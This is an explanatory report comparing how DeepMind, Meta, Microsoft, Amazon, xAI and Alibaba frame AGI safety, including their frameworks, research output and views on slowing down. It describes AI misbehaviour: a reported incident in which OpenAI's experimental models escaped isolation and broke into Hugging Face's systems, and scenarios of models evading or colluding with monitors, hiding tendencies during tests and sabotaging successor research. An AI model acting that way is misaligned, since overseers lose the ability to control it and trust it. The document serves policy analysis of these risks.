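# How large technology companies' AGI programmes differ on safety, and what the public evidence shows

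## The companies, their AGI programmes and the meaning of safety posture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Several of the world's largest technology companies have named one or the other as a goal: Alphabet (through Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, SpaceX (through xAI) and Alibaba. Most of them grew large on other businesses, such as advertising, retail, office software and rockets, and now also train general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide variety of tasks.

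The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries, sorts the risks of such models into three groups. People can misuse the models for fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. The models can malfunction, which in the worst case means that people lose control of them. Their widespread use can also disrupt work and weaken people's autonomy. A few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of what companies do about these risks into law, but most of it is still voluntary, so the large companies can choose differently.

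### The six programmes

Google DeepMind is owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and Hassabis ran it until August 2026. According to Daily Sabah's *DeepMind to be led by Turk as Google shakes up AI division*, he then became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the lab. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, attributed the change to a restructuring that followed model delays and a string of departures. The lab aims to build AGI, which Hassabis wrote that he feels is "close at hand". Its models are called Gemini. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes Gemini 4 Carbon as the company's most powerful model. According to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), it became available to developers,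 businesses, scientists and consumers on November 10.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, which Alexandr Wang leads. The lab released its first model in April 2026, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, date from October. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) presents them as a step toward "personal superintelligence" for the billions of people who use Meta's products. A newer model, Muse Ember, is the smallest of the family, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). Meta uses the word "superintelligence" more loosely than usual. It stresses a reliable memory for what matters to the user and persistence at long tasks, which would make for a very good assistant but not necessarily a system that far exceeds people.

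Mustafa Suleyman, another co-founder of DeepMind, runs Microsoft's AI business. Ali Farhadi, who leads its Superintelligence team, describes the long-term mission as self-sufficiency, meaning frontier models of Microsoft's own, according to Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). The company's November 2026 releases were specialised models for coding, cybersecurity, images and speech, and The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* notes that a general-purpose frontier model is still in development. MAI-Base-2 is a likely foundation for that model. It had just finished pretraining (the first and costly stage, in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of text and images) when Microsoft announced it in October. Suleyman told staff that it beats the base model under OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using a quarter of the computing power, according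 to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relays Business Insider in *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). Microsoft made that comparison in private, so outsiders have only his word for it. Microsoft still uses OpenAI's models in Copilot, its AI assistant.

Amazon has had an organisation with AGI in its name since 2023. The organisation trains the Nova models, whose second generation Amazon announced in December 2025. That month, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, put the AGI team, the chip designers and the quantum computing group under one executive, Peter DeSantis. The name makes Amazon's intent clear, but readers can learn little from it alone about what Amazon would count as success.

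Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, acquired it in February 2026. xAI's stated mission is to understand the universe, and Musk has repeatedly predicted that AGI is close. People can use its models, called Grok, in a separate app or inside the social network X, which xAI bought in 2025.

Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company, trains the Qwen models. In September 2025, its chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and artificial superintelligence as the final goal. Alibaba has let the public download many Qwen models but has kept some of its largest ones on its own servers.

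### Large companies without a clear AGI aim

Six other large companies train strong models, but it is unclear whether they are trying to build AGI. Apple develops models for its own devices, and in January 2026 it agreed with Google to base the next generation of them on Gemini, which a company racing to build AGI on its own would be unlikely to do. NVIDIA sells the chips that most of the industry depends on and publishes its Nemotron models largely for others to build on. Huawei is in a similar position, with its Ascend chips and Pangu models.

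ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most doubtful case of the six. Its Seed research team describes its purpose as finding new approaches to general intelligence, which is close to an AGI programme, but the company as a whole does not describe itself that way. Tencent builds its Hunyuan models mainly into its games, messaging and cloud businesses. Baidu makes the Ernie models, and its chief executive, Robin Li, said in 2024 that AGI was more than ten years away.

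These descriptions are based on statements from 2024 to early 2026, and some may be out of date as of December 2026. Companies in this industry change their aims quickly. For example, Meta began the overhaul that led to Muse Wonder only fourteen months before the model came out.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable at the time. Google DeepMind instead applies the term to its own most powerful models, and by that definition every developer has a frontier model, even if its models are far less capable than its competitors'. The difference matters when a company makes promises about its frontier models, because "we test all our frontier models" covers only the models the company chooses to call frontier models.

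The term AGI is also loosely defined. Daily Sabah explains it as the point where software matches human thinking, but doesn't specify whose thinking, on which tasks or at what cost. Two companies can therefore both say they are building AGI and mean quite different systems.

Before a company releases a strong new model, it may test whether the model could help someone do severe harm. Many companies have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A framework usually contains capability thresholds, which are levels of a dangerous ability at which the company commits to stronger protection. Google calls these Critical Capability Levels. One threshold might be the point at which a model gives an untrained person serious help in making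 a biological weapon.

If a model reaches a threshold, or if testers cannot rule out that it has, the company is supposed to add safeguards. These are measures that lower the risk, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, watching how customers use it, or guarding its files against theft. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

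The company then describes its tests and the model's limits in a model report, which many companies call a model card or system card. Google DeepMind puts the full results in longer safety reports and a summary in the model card.

How a company releases a model affects how much control it keeps afterwards. Usually customers send requests to the company's servers, where the company can monitor them, block some and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. With open weights, the company publishes the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and anyone can run and modify the model. The company cannot take the weights back, and a capable user can remove the model's tendency to refuse certain requests. Some companies use arrangements in between, such as Microsoft, which licenses the weights of its new models to customers who want to adapt them. More people then hold the weights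 than if the models stayed on Microsoft's servers, but unlike with open weights, Microsoft knows who they are.

### Safety posture

A company's safety posture consists of what it promises to do about the dangers of its AI, what it does about them, and what has happened with its systems. Each part needs a different kind of evidence.

Statements are the easiest evidence to collect. In an interview carried in The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026), Suleyman named alignment, the work of making AI behave as its makers intend, as his top priority. A remark like that is easy to make and would be hard to hold anyone to. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is firmer. TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem* reports that the code commits the company's models to accept human intervention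 and shutdown. Someone with access to the models could test whether they comply.

Conduct covers the tests a company runs, the people it employs on safety, the releases it holds back and how it treats employees who raise concerns. The public can't see much of this. Outcomes are what the systems have done in the world, including accidents and misuse. They depend partly on luck, so a careful company can have several accidents in a short time while a careless one goes years without a serious one.

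Meta is an example of how a company's written policy and its conduct can differ. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine AI companies, found the quality of Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but also found that Meta undermined the policy by actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company. Someone who read only the policy would rate Meta fairly well on this point because they would not know about the enforcement.

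Good conduct does not guarantee a good outcome either. The same panel ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, using evidence the institute gathered up to June 3, 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's experimental models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's ranking could still be right, since OpenAI may well test more thoroughly than its rivals and still have fallen short of what its models required. But the incident is a reason not to assume that a company with a high mark on one layer does well on the other two.

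Conduct is also hard to judge because an outsider often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that reveals little. The Future of Life Institute reported no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, even though xAI has published a safety framework. xAI was also among the companies that did not answer the institute's survey. The finding is bad for xAI either way, but it supports only the claim that xAI has shown no sign of a real safety team, not that it has none.

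### Why OpenAI and Anthropic serve as comparators

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are useful reference points because most comparative studies include them and because they are mainly AI businesses rather than conglomerates. If Google and OpenAI handle a danger in the same way, being part of a conglomerate probably does not explain how Google handles it.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two comparators, also had the highest scores in the institute's index, with a C+ and a C respectively. Google DeepMind came just behind, also with a C, while Meta got a D+, Alibaba Cloud a D- and xAI an F. On existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping control of far more capable AI, neither comparator scored above a D+. The index leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, so there is less to compare for two of the six programmes.

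The comparators are also not independent, because they have taken investment from the companies they are compared with. Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and holds a stake that, according to 凤凰网, may be worth more than $100 billion. Amazon and Google have each invested billions in Anthropic.

### What is different about a conglomerate

The most obvious difference is that some companies have large incomes from outside AI. A company that depends on AI needs its next model to sell, whereas Alphabet could hold a model back for months and still have its income from search advertising. That income should make it easier to be cautious, but it is not clear that it does in practice. It also lets a conglomerate keep training larger models without persuading outside investors each time, and its shareholders may dislike delay as much as any other company's. Alphabet's shares closed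 4% down on the day it announced the change at DeepMind, at a time when a more powerful Gemini model seemed to be running late, though a single day's share price is weak evidence.

Conglomerates also start with large security and legal departments, which a young AI company has to build. At Alibaba, for example, the Qwen team and the group's security team each handle part of the safety work. Experience in protecting customer data and fighting intruders is useful for guarding a model's files. It is probably less useful for dealing with a model that misbehaves on its own, a problem these departments were not set up to handle. Lawyers can make a company more careful about what it releases and also about what it admits.

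A conglomerate can also use its products to put a model in front of a huge number of people who never sought one out. Google lists Gemini features in Search, Workspace, Maps, Pixel phones, Apple CarPlay and a new line of glasses, and in the United States Gemini can now make phone calls and payments for its users. Not all of these products run on the same model. Search uses Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which is faster and lighter than Carbon, so a safety report on Google's strongest model may not describe the one most people use. A flaw can also do more damage in a product that spends money than in one that only answers questions.

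Finally, some conglomerates distribute other developers' models. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, its cloud service. Google Cloud offers Meta's Muse models, according to Mint, although Google and Meta compete. A full account of Microsoft's or Google's safety posture would have to include how it handles other developers' models, and a framework written for a company's own models may not cover them.

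## What each company says about the dangers of AGI, and the research behind it

The companies disagree about the main danger of AGI. Google DeepMind's researchers concentrate on people who misuse a model and on models that act against their developers' wishes. Mustafa Suleyman at Microsoft worries about systems that keep improving until nobody can contain them. Mark Zuckerberg at Meta is most concerned that a few institutions will control superintelligence. Elon Musk has argued that an AI built to seek the truth would be safe. Alibaba and Amazon have said much less.

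### Google DeepMind's research plan

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed position. Its 30 authors include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The paper explains how the lab would try to prevent harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole. It considers a system that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

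They group the risks into four areas:

- **Misuse:** a person deliberately uses the AI to cause harm, for example to attack a power grid.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. It might give a wrong answer that survives human checking, although it has the information to recognise the error.
- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without knowing that it will, for example by overloading a power line that needed repair.
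- **Structural risks:** many people, organisations and AI systems interact in a harmful way, and no single one of them is at fault.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. It excludes mistakes on the grounds that ordinary testing should prevent most severe ones, and structural risks on the grounds that they need new norms or institutions that an AI developer can't easily create. Leaving out structural risks is a big omission, because they include people gradually handing over so many decisions to AI that they lose control without any system rebelling.

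To prevent misuse, the lab would follow its safety framework, testing for dangerous abilities and adding safeguards where it finds any. A separate team would then try to break these safeguards. The team would get advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences, because a real attacker might try much harder than a tester.

There are two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend, which is difficult once the model can do work that people cannot judge. The main proposed solution is "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people check AI. For example, two copies of a model could show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers, including subtle errors the judge might miss alone. The developers then train the model on these judgements and look for unusual situations where it still behaves badly.

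For the second line of defence, the developers assume that the training has failed. They treat the model like an employee they don't trust, limiting what it can access and logging what it does. A monitoring system that uses little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. The paper acknowledges that the monitors could be misaligned too, and might not report what they find.

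They want to combine this work into safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. The simplest safety case is that a model could not cause severe harm even if it tried. In 2025 they thought this argument worked for the models of the time but might soon stop working. An argument based on a thorough understanding of how a model works inside would be stronger, but they say the field is far from having one.

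The plan assumes that current methods of building AI will continue to dominate and that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. It also assumes that powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though the timing is uncertain, and that AI systems that do research could speed up AI progress. Finally, it assumes that abilities will grow without large jumps as long as computing power and research effort grow gradually.

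The last assumption matters most, because it lets the lab test its methods as it goes and put off problems that are not yet in sight. But the paper assumes only that progress will be gradual relative to computing power and research effort, not relative to the calendar, so if AI speeds up research, many small steps could happen within a few months. The lab proposes using AI to speed up safety research as well, but admits it can't predict which kind of research would benefit more in the long run.

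Superintelligence is one of the problems they defer. They expect that by the time it arrives, automated researchers will have replaced human ones, and each generation of aligned AI will help align the next. This plan depends on the first line of defence, training, having worked. A misaligned model might still sabotage the research on its successor even if the lab has contained it, and people would find that hard to detect.

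The paper also defers work on "goal drift", in which a model's goals change as it reasons and learns during use. It argues that models learned too little during use for this to be a near-term worry, but says the lab should keep watching for improvement in such learning. The argument relies on evidence from early 2025 and may not hold for current models.

Shah and colleagues call their plan a roadmap rather than a solution, and it leaves DeepMind free to change course. According to the Future of Life Institute, DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, announced such a change in December 2025, moving from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models to more practical ones.

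### Microsoft's limits on scope and autonomy

Microsoft came to the subject late, partly because its contract with OpenAI had barred it from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported. Once it was free to pursue AGI, it set up a superintelligence team. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes the team's aim as very advanced AI that stays under human control and serves people.

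His main idea is to limit what a system is for and how much it can do on its own. He thinks several systems that each far exceed people in one field would be easier to contain and align than one system that exceeds them at everything. His example is MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved at most about 20%. A system can be extremely good at diagnosis without being able to run a company or improve its own code.

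Suleyman writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met has a reassuring answer to how to guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter. He also told Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Albergotti took this to mean that Microsoft would accept less than the maximum capability in return for control.

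However, it is unclear how narrow Microsoft's systems will be. Suleyman also promises everyone an AI companion that helps across several fields, including learning, work and emotional strain. Microsoft is also developing a general-purpose frontier model. Suleyman recognises that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, so a company that accepts tight limits could fall behind. Microsoft's draft code of conduct requires its models to accept shutdown, but the company still needs a way to make a highly capable model comply.

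### Meta's balance of power

Zuckerberg wrote only briefly about danger in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (July 2025). He said that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source.

He gave a much fuller argument in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people want different things. He thinks the safest course is to give everyone a superintelligent agent that pursues its user's goals, within legal and safety limits, and to let these agents check one another. He says that someone with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity, where he expects widely available AI to help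 everyone fix their systems.

I expect the argument to work best where attack and defence are roughly balanced, as they are between two lawyers in front of a judge. A biological attack may be different, because an attacker needs to succeed only once and a vaccine takes time to make and distribute. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to continue reducing this risk and governments to control dangerous materials. He also notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He says the strategy should change if harmful examples emerge. Shah and colleagues reject waiting for examples when the harm could be severe, because the first one might already be a catastrophe. This is probably the most important disagreement between Google's and Meta's published positions.

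Zuckerberg also thinks that widespread use will show that alignment has worked, because people won't give an agent sensitive tasks unless they trust it. If billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, he reasons, developers must have solved alignment with individuals' interests. But people can also trust a misaligned agent. Shah and colleagues describe a misaligned system whose answers stand up to human scrutiny, so its users would have no obvious reason to stop using it.

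His plan for AI that improves itself is for companies to reserve most of their computing power for people's own goals. He acknowledges that such an AI might learn to use computing power 100 times as efficiently. If it had a fifth of the computing power and didn't share the improvement, it would have 25 times the effective capacity of everything else combined, even though the company had kept its promise. Sharing the improvement would help, but safety would then depend on that sharing rather than on how the computing power was divided.

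Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. The objection is a little unfair because Zuckerberg does discuss human control of self-improving AI, though his answer relies heavily on rival systems keeping each other in check. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's president, went further, telling Fortune (2026) that Meta's path leads to "human replacement and disempowerment".

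### xAI, Alibaba and Amazon

At xAI's launch, Musk argued that an AI trying to understand the universe would want to preserve humanity, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. But a curious system could find people interesting and still treat them as experimental subjects, and accurate beliefs about the world don't by themselves give a system good aims. His argument also leaves out what xAI would do if a model had other aims. The Future of Life Institute found no strategy at xAI for keeping control of far more capable AI. It noted some early efforts, including the company's risk management framework, but saw no evidence of later progress.

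In his September 2025 speech, Alibaba's Eddie Wu described three stages on the way to artificial superintelligence: AI learns from people, then assists them, and finally improves itself and surpasses them. The institute found no public strategy from Alibaba for managing the risks of the last stage. Its reviewers thought that Alibaba and other Chinese companies without their own frameworks relied too much on government guidance. China's national AI safety framework calls for preventing a loss of control that could threaten humanity, but only as a principle, leaving the technical work to others.

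Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework in February 2025. It covers the risk that models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research. The framework is mainly a policy for testing and releasing models, so it is closer to Google's safety framework than to Shah and colleagues' research plan. The institute did not assess Amazon, so its findings don't show whether Amazon has a fuller plan.

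### Published research and the people who do it

A company can describe a plan without putting much work into it. One rough check is how much safety research it publishes. The Future of Life Institute counted publications up to May 31, 2026 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misuse or misalignment:

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
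| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic (comparator) | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| OpenAI (comparator) | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |

The count leaves out Microsoft and Amazon, as well as model reports and research on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

Google DeepMind's total is close to Anthropic's and more than four times Meta's. Its yearly count fell from 13 publications in 2023 to 9 in 2025, but the company published 7 in the first five months of 2026, so there is no sign that the decline is continuing.

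Counting papers favours companies whose scientists expect to publish, such as DeepMind, which began as a research lab. Another company might put the same effort into monitoring its models or securing its servers and publish no papers about it. A company may also keep useful findings secret for commercial reasons. A short paper on one experiment counts as much as the long plan by Shah and colleagues, and the total depends on someone's judgement of which papers are "plausibly helpful".

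How the papers were collected may also affect the counts. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the monitoring project AI Lab Watch, built the original list up to July 2025. The institute extended it and added xAI and Alibaba through its own research, which may have missed some work. I wouldn't read anything into the difference between 40 and 46, but the difference between 40 and zero is harder to explain by publishing habits alone.

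Figures for the size of safety teams are scarcer. Meta has a team for preparedness, adversarial testing and alignment, and another for AI security, but the institute gives no headcount for either. At Microsoft, Suleyman calls his superintelligence team "small", but that describes the whole team, not just the people working on safety. DeepMind's plan has 30 authors, but one of them had already left, and co-authors don't necessarily work on safety full time. For comparison, Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, told the institute that its safety centre had more than ten technical staff.

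Companies can also help outside researchers, who often lack money and access to strong models. The institute reports that Google DeepMind provides mentors for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and runs a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year. The institute took that range from a third-party directory of grants, so it may be inaccurate. OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research, and Anthropic runs a paid fellowship with its own researchers as mentors.

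The institute found no mentoring programme or dedicated grants for safety research at Meta, xAI or Alibaba. Meta did give outside evaluators access to several versions of Muse Spark before its release. Researchers can study the weights of Alibaba's open-weight models without asking permission, which may help some of them more than a small grant would, although Alibaba could release the weights without caring about safety research.

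### Whether to slow down

In 2026 some AI leaders began to say that development might need to slow. Semafor reported that OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, for regulation to "pace the frontier". In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to do the same.

Demis Hassabis had said earlier in the year that he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute says that his statement and similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic all came with heavy conditions. Several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. Nobody offered to go first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind, so his statement may not reflect what the lab would do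 now.

In a post on September 15, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. Every lab, he wrote, has the responsibility and the incentive to move at the pace that safe training requires (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026), because users will avoid agents that don't follow their wishes and companies are liable for harm. He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026). He also supported independent evaluators, which is part of what Amodei wanted.

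These incentives are strongest for harms that customers notice or can sue over, and weaker for a rare catastrophe that would cost far more than any company could pay.

A month earlier, Zuckerberg had warned that a policy delaying American models by even a month could endanger the country's lead. This is compatible with delaying Muse if he objects to delays that others impose. He also allowed for exceptions in Meta's August essay, where he accepted that more time might produce safer solutions when American labs are far enough ahead, and that labs should "coordinate and adjust" if a self-improving AI shows signs of harmful behaviour. That comes close to a conditional slowdown, although he doesn't say how strong the signs would have to be.

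Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argued that coordination fails if one party refuses to take part. Hassabis's conditions have this problem, because a lab that will pause only if its main rivals do has a reason to continue when a rival as large as Meta declines.

Musk responded "Dario is right" to Amodei's proposal, the Indian news agency ANI reported in September 2026. He set no conditions in his reply and didn't commit xAI to anything. His record is also a reason for caution, because he signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and xAI was incorporated that same month.

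### How much a company can plan in advance

The Future of Life Institute expects companies trying to build AGI to have detailed plans that are very likely to solve the control problem in time. It also wants to know when they would stop development and how they would keep insiders from using superintelligence to seize power. It found no explicit strategy for ensuring control even at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. None of the nine companies it assessed had published a numerical limit on the risk of losing control.

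The institute reports that its reviewers judged the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate" in July 2026. They doubted that studying a model's inner workings or reading its written reasoning would be enough, because finding a dangerous tendency does not remove it.

The companies' best defence is that plans have to follow the evidence. Shah and colleagues argue that precautions against distant risks may be unworkable or unnecessary, and that safeguards are much easier to design once researchers know how a dangerous ability will arise. They would act now on risks they can foresee and defer work on more speculative ones. That seems reasonable if progress is gradual enough to give a warning and safety research is fast enough to use it. Otherwise, the lab may discover the problem too late to fix it.

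The two sides agree on more than the harsh verdict suggests. DeepMind's researchers say that many problems remain unsolved, and Suleyman says that nobody has a reassuring answer on control. They disagree about whether companies should keep building more capable systems in the meantime. Uncertainty is a good reason to leave the technical details of a superintelligence plan open, but it is a much weaker reason for a company not to say which test results would make it stop.

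## How the safety frameworks work and what they bind a company to do

Safety frameworks are where companies come closest to naming the test results that would make them stop. Many trace back to voluntary commitments that sixteen AI developers made in May 2024 with the support of several governments, according to Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026). Each company writes and interprets its own framework, and can change it. Microsoft, for example, promises to publish important changes within 30 days of adopting them, so a looser rule could apply for a few weeks before the public heard of it.

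According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, frameworks typically follow the capability thresholds with a second kind of threshold, which marks how much risk the company will accept when it trains or releases a model (*Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds*, 2025). Companies describe the dangerous abilities in some detail but say much less about acceptable risk, where they keep most of their discretion.

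### Google's framework step by step

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April 17. It covers four areas:

- **Weapons:** a model helps someone develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.
- **Cyberattacks:** a model helps someone prepare or carry out an attack on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses a model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Google calls this threshold exploratory because the research is at an early stage.
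- **AI research and misalignment:** a model speeds up AI development so much, or evades oversight so well, that society becomes less able to manage the risks.

For each area, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm, then defines the Critical Capability Level as the smallest set of abilities the model would need. For weapons, a model reaches the level if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google does not say how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe.

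Google assesses a new frontier model against these levels before its first external release. The main tests are early-warning evaluations, which measure how close the model is to a level. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing power, because an attacker might do the same. To assess a model's ability to do AI research, Google can also look at how much its models speed up its own work, since it doubts that outsiders would put much more effort into this than it does. Google fully assesses later versions of a model only if it believes their abilities have grown enough to undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

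Each critical level has an alert threshold slightly below it. A model that crosses this threshold might reach the critical level before the next full assessment, so Google has to examine it more closely and draw up a response plan. Most plans will consist of safeguards. But if Google concludes that the risk is still acceptable and the model is far from the critical level, it can move the alert threshold instead, so an alert does not always lead to more protection. Google may have a good reason to move the threshold, such as a test that turned out to be too easy.

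Google then recommends how well the whole industry should guard model weights against theft, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. For models that reach the weapons, cyber or manipulation thresholds, it recommends level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as background checks and round-the-clock monitoring. Google recognises that governments might want to steal a model that is good at hacking, but argues that defenders will adapt and that stronger security would hold back innovation too much. It recommends level 3 for models that have already made AI progress much faster than in the past, and level 4 for models that could replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

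The other safeguards include safety training, monitoring, checks on users' identities and rewards for people who report weaknesses. Google tests how well they work and estimates the remaining risk. If the model has reached a critical level, Google also has to write a safety case.

Finally, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can consider how well the safeguards work, how widely Google will release the model, how often people have misused similar models and what rivals offer. There is no numerical limit on acceptable risk. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and says that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". A company could follow every step carefully and still release a model that most outside experts would consider too dangerous.

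*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, judged the update an improvement overall but found the new governance section thin. It criticised Google for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Google's commitment to inform others is also weak. The company only "aims" to share information with the authorities if a model at a critical level poses a serious risk to public safety that Google has not dealt with.

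### The new Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical levels and are meant to catch harm that is significant but not severe. There are two so far, and a model reaches the one for weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources creates a material risk of an attack causing harm on that scale.

The other level concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it is good enough at learning about its circumstances and getting around basic oversight that Google cannot rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. This wording puts the burden on Google to show that the model lacks the ability. Once a model reaches this level, Google has to reassess the risk of misalignment periodically, including the risk from use inside the company. It might then add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written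 reasoning.

Google has to do less at these levels than at the critical ones. It has to assess the remaining risk but does not have to write a safety case, and it recommends no particular level of security. It can also accept the risk of a stealthy model if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This would be hard to judge with confidence, because a model that can get around oversight may also be able to hide its tendencies during tests.

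Google has not set a tracked level for cyberattacks or manipulation, although it says it may add more tracked levels. The framework might therefore require nothing of Google for a model that could help with many medium-sized cyberattacks but not a severe one, though Google's other policies could still apply.

### Internal use and further development

Google's requirements depend on what it plans to do with a model that has reached one of the levels:

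| Requirement | External release | High-risk internal use | Further development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards at a weapons, cyber or manipulation level | Yes | No | No |
| Adequate safeguards at an AI research or stealth level | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adequate protection of the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |

High-risk internal use means employees use the model for work that could enable a severe threat, such as automating AI research or building the company's own security systems. Google treats misuse differently because it believes background checks and limits on access are enough to stop its own employees from misusing a model. Misalignment does not depend on release, because a model could sabotage a research project without any outsider using it.

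The last column is the most worrying. If a model reaches a critical level halfway through its development, Google can continue to train it as long as the company protects the weights adequately. The timing of the tests adds to the problem, because Google promises a full assessment before the first external release but not before employees start to use the model. It runs smaller checks during development, but the safeguards for internal use depend on knowing that the model has reached a critical level, and Google could discover that late.

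Google can also give a model to a few trusted external testers without a full assessment if its governance body finds the risk acceptable. This exception is sensible when the testers are looking for dangers, but its wording also covers other small private releases.

### How the other companies' frameworks compare

Three of the other large companies changed their frameworks in 2026. Microsoft's current version dates from February, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* reached version 2 in April, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on June 30. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* appears to be unchanged since February 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's approach, which has been in effect since August 2025.

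| | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domains** | Cyber; chemical and biological; loss of control | CBRN; cyber; autonomy; loss of control; manipulation | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | CBRN; cyber; loss of control; manipulation | Cyber; CBRN; manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| **Thresholds** | Whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, with some test scores | Four levels, from low to critical; none yet for loss of control or manipulation | One per domain, such as "material uplift" for a moderately skilled hacker | "Acceptable" risk; mentions risk tiers but does not publish them | Five classes based on use, abilities and autonomy |
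| **Required safeguards** | Enough to reduce the risk to moderate or lower | Enough to reduce the risk to low or medium | "Appropriate" safety and security measures | "Appropriate" measures, such as refusal training and monitoring | Engineers choose them; riskier classes get more oversight |
| **Internal deployment** | Counts as deployment; Meta regularly assesses the risk | No separate rule | No limit on internal use | Risk must be acceptable for any use | Assessment begins at the design stage |
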